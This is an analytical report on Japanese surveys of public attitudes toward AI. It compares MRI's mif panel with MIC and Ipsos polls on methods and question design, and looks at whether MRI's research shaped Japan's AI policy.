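| Main AI questions | Which of these worry you about Japan's future? | Have you used it? How risky is each of these? | Do you trust it? How worried are you about each of these? |
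| Access | Paid subscription | Free, including for commercial use | Free slides |

All three are web surveys, so comparing them can't reveal a shared bias. Excluding people who are offline should bias the results only slightly. MIC's summary of the white paper includes a separate survey of 42,214 people, in which more than 90% of every age group from 13 to 69 used the internet in 2025. Those results, applied to mif's age mix, imply that about 4% of people aged 20 to 69 are offline. If offline people differed from internet users by 10 points on a question about AI, mif's result would be off by only 0.4 points, about the same as its margin of sampling error. People who are online but never join survey panels are a much larger group.

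The main advantage of mif is its sample size. In a random sample, the 95% margin of error for an answer near 50% is about 7 points for an age group of 206 people, but 1.4 points for a group of 5,202, the number of people in their 20s in mif. However, the public benefits little from this precision while MRI doesn't publish its AI answers by age.

MIC's terms of reuse let anyone copy and adapt most of the white paper and its Excel and CSV files, as long as they credit the source. Anyone can therefore recalculate the figures for teenagers for free, while doing the same with mif's data on worries about AI would require a subscription.

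### Why Japan looks pessimistic in international polls

Japan is usually among the more pessimistic countries in polls about AI. *AI Pessimism in Japan*, a March 2026 article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, discusses a survey by the polling company Ipsos of more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries, including about 1,000 in Japan. Japanese respondents had little confidence that AI would improve their lives or society in the next three to five years, and were much less hopeful than people in China. Yet in mif's 2025 survey, only 14% of respondents ticked the worry about AI taking jobs.

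The difference comes mostly from the questions, as it did between mif and NIRA's survey. Ipsos asks people to judge AI on its own, so someone who doubts that AI will help the job market counts as a pessimist, even if they rarely think about it. For example, a 55-year-old shop worker who expects nothing good from AI but worries much more about pensions and the weak yen would be a pessimist in Ipsos's results, while mif might record no worry about AI at all.

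MIC's survey gives an idea of how large this effect can be. MIC asked people to rate 11 risks of AI one at a time, and between 65% and 75% called each one a risk. Mistaking fake images, video or audio for real ones ranked highest. At least 65% saw a risk in a new item, AI recommendations that bias people's thinking without their noticing, compared with the 14.5% of mif respondents who ticked weakened judgement in 2024. The two items differ and the surveys were about a year and a half apart, but those differences hardly explain a gap of 50 points.

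Rating questions have their own problem because agreeing is easy, and most people will say yes when asked whether something bad is a risk. The 75% is therefore no closer to the "true" level of worry than mif's 14%. Ratings are better for comparing AI risks with each other, while mif is better for comparing AI with other national problems. AI does not stand out in mif, where the worry about jobs ranked only 21st of 29 in 2024.

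The question format doesn't explain why Japan differs from other countries in the same poll. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation article suggests three causes: a bleak economic outlook, low trust in institutions, and low use of AI combined with concerns about it. Use at work was low in Japan, at about 19% of employees according to an OECD figure cited in the article, compared with 30 to 55% in the other countries with comparable data. The OECD figure is a useful check on the 14.6% in MRI's worker survey, although it covers AI in general.

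Low use is now a weaker explanation for pessimism about AI. The article cites a 2023 survey in which 36% of 18-year-olds had used generative AI, but MIC's latest figure for people aged 15 to 19 is 91.7%. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of pessimism, people should have become less wary as use spread.

MIC's risk ratings moved the other way. Averaged across the items, the share of respondents who saw a risk rose from about 61% to 69% in a year. The share who saw little or no risk stayed at 18 or 19%, while "don't know" fell from 21% to 12%. Most people who previously had no opinion seem to have become wary. The new teenage respondents and the extra item may explain some of the change, and people can see risks in AI and still like it overall. But these results show no sign that experience with AI makes people less aware of its dangers.

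### Who carried out the official surveys

The available evidence suggests that NTT Data Institute of Management Consulting, not MRI, ran the survey behind MIC's figures, though MRI also does survey work for ministries. The firm's *デジタルテクノロジーの高度化とその活用に関する調査研究* (2024), a study for MIC, included a survey of 1,030 people in Japan, with 206 in each of five age groups, drawn from a panel belonging to the survey company Macromill.

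NTT Data Institute of Management Consulting also produced a second MIC study in March 2024, with the same title as the study behind the 2026 survey, and another in March 2025 on the spread of digital technology. MIC does not name the 2026 contractor in its note on method. The groups of 206 match the 2024 design, but MIC could have given that design to a different firm. The Consumer Commission does not name a contractor in its description of its method either. Nothing in these documents justifies crediting MRI with either survey.

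### Citations in policy documents

A policy document that cites MRI's surveys would be the clearest sign that they had influenced AI policy. MRI's April 2026 brochure lists books and white papers that have used mif, but the only white paper is the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's 2024 one on nuclear energy. The list is promotional and may be incomplete, though MRI would have had good reason to include a white paper on AI that used mif.

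No MRI survey on AI appears in MIC's summary of its 2026 white paper, in the white paper's account of how individuals use AI and view its risks, or in the Consumer Commission's main results. This is unsurprising because both bodies had newer surveys of their own. MRI's figures could still appear in the white paper's third chapter, on the problems AI raises, or in the government's AI Basic Plan, the papers of its AI Strategy Council or the records of the Diet, Japan's parliament.

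The closest example of policy use is MRI's 2017 survey of young workers, two thirds of whom expected AI or robots to affect their jobs in some way. The labour ministry's website hosts MRI's own slides of the results, so the ministry received the work but may not have relied on it.

Similar themes are weak evidence that MRI influenced the white paper. The foreword, 総務省's *令和8年版 情報通信白書の公表にあたって* (2026), lists harm to employment and over-dependence among the risks of AI, alongside false output, security problems and heavy electricity use. The first two resemble mif's two AI worries, but they are common around the world, and officials could have identified them without MRI.

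The shared word "trust" is also weak evidence that the government drew on MRI's work. MRI proposed "trusted" generative AI in August 2024, and the subtitle of the government's AI Basic Plan of December 2025 refers to "trustworthy AI", but governments and companies in many countries use that phrase. A more distinctive match, such as MRI's estimate of 21 trillion yen, would be much better evidence.

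### Contracts, advisers and MRI's own proposals

MRI could also influence policy through work that ministries pay for. In its care-home trials for the health ministry, care providers and technology developers propose ways to save labour, and the trials test how the most promising proposals affect care quality and staff workload. The results could well affect policy on robots and other technology in care homes, but the evidence would come from the trials, not from public opinion surveys.

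A ministry could also pay to survey the panel directly, as the Cabinet Office did in 2021 to measure awareness of Society 5.0. A similar survey on AI would be quick to arrange and would give officials the detail that MRI's public figures lack, though the public would benefit only if the ministry published the results.

MRI staff could also present AI survey results at government meetings, as Yoko Takeda did with other mif results at the Cabinet Office forum in 2024. Even a seat on an AI council would show only that MRI had access, and it would take meeting minutes or a cited survey figure to show that a survey had affected a decision.

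Finally, MRI publishes proposals under its own name, and some reach official bodies. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, hosts slides on 三菱総合研究所's *未来社会構想2050*, MRI's 2019 vision of Japan in 2050. MRI followed this with a new vision in May 2025, which looks ahead to 2040. It expects Japan to fall to fifth place among the world's economies by then, and makes three proposals:

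- Give everyone AI as a partner, to raise productivity and overcome the labour shortage.
- Make Japan more self-sufficient in digital technology, by investing in its strongest industries and building up domestic suppliers in selected fields.
- Use digital technology to make public services such as health care, social care and infrastructure much more efficient.

MRI published this vision on 26 May 2025, too late to shape the AI promotion act that Japan passed that month. It could have influenced the AI Basic Plan seven months later. The vision and the plan have a similar outlook, since the government wants to promote AI to address social problems and warned in the plan that "Japan cannot afford to fall behind". But those ideas were already common in Japanese politics. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party had set the goal of making Japan "the world's most AI-friendly country" in April 2024.

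MRI cites no survey in its press release for the vision, but it mentions growing anxiety about the future as public finances weaken, which matches the top worry in mif. On AI, it says only that risks will emerge as productivity rises and that Japan should limit the harm from the changes MRI proposes. It uses "trust" to mean Japan's good reputation abroad, not whether people in Japan trust AI.
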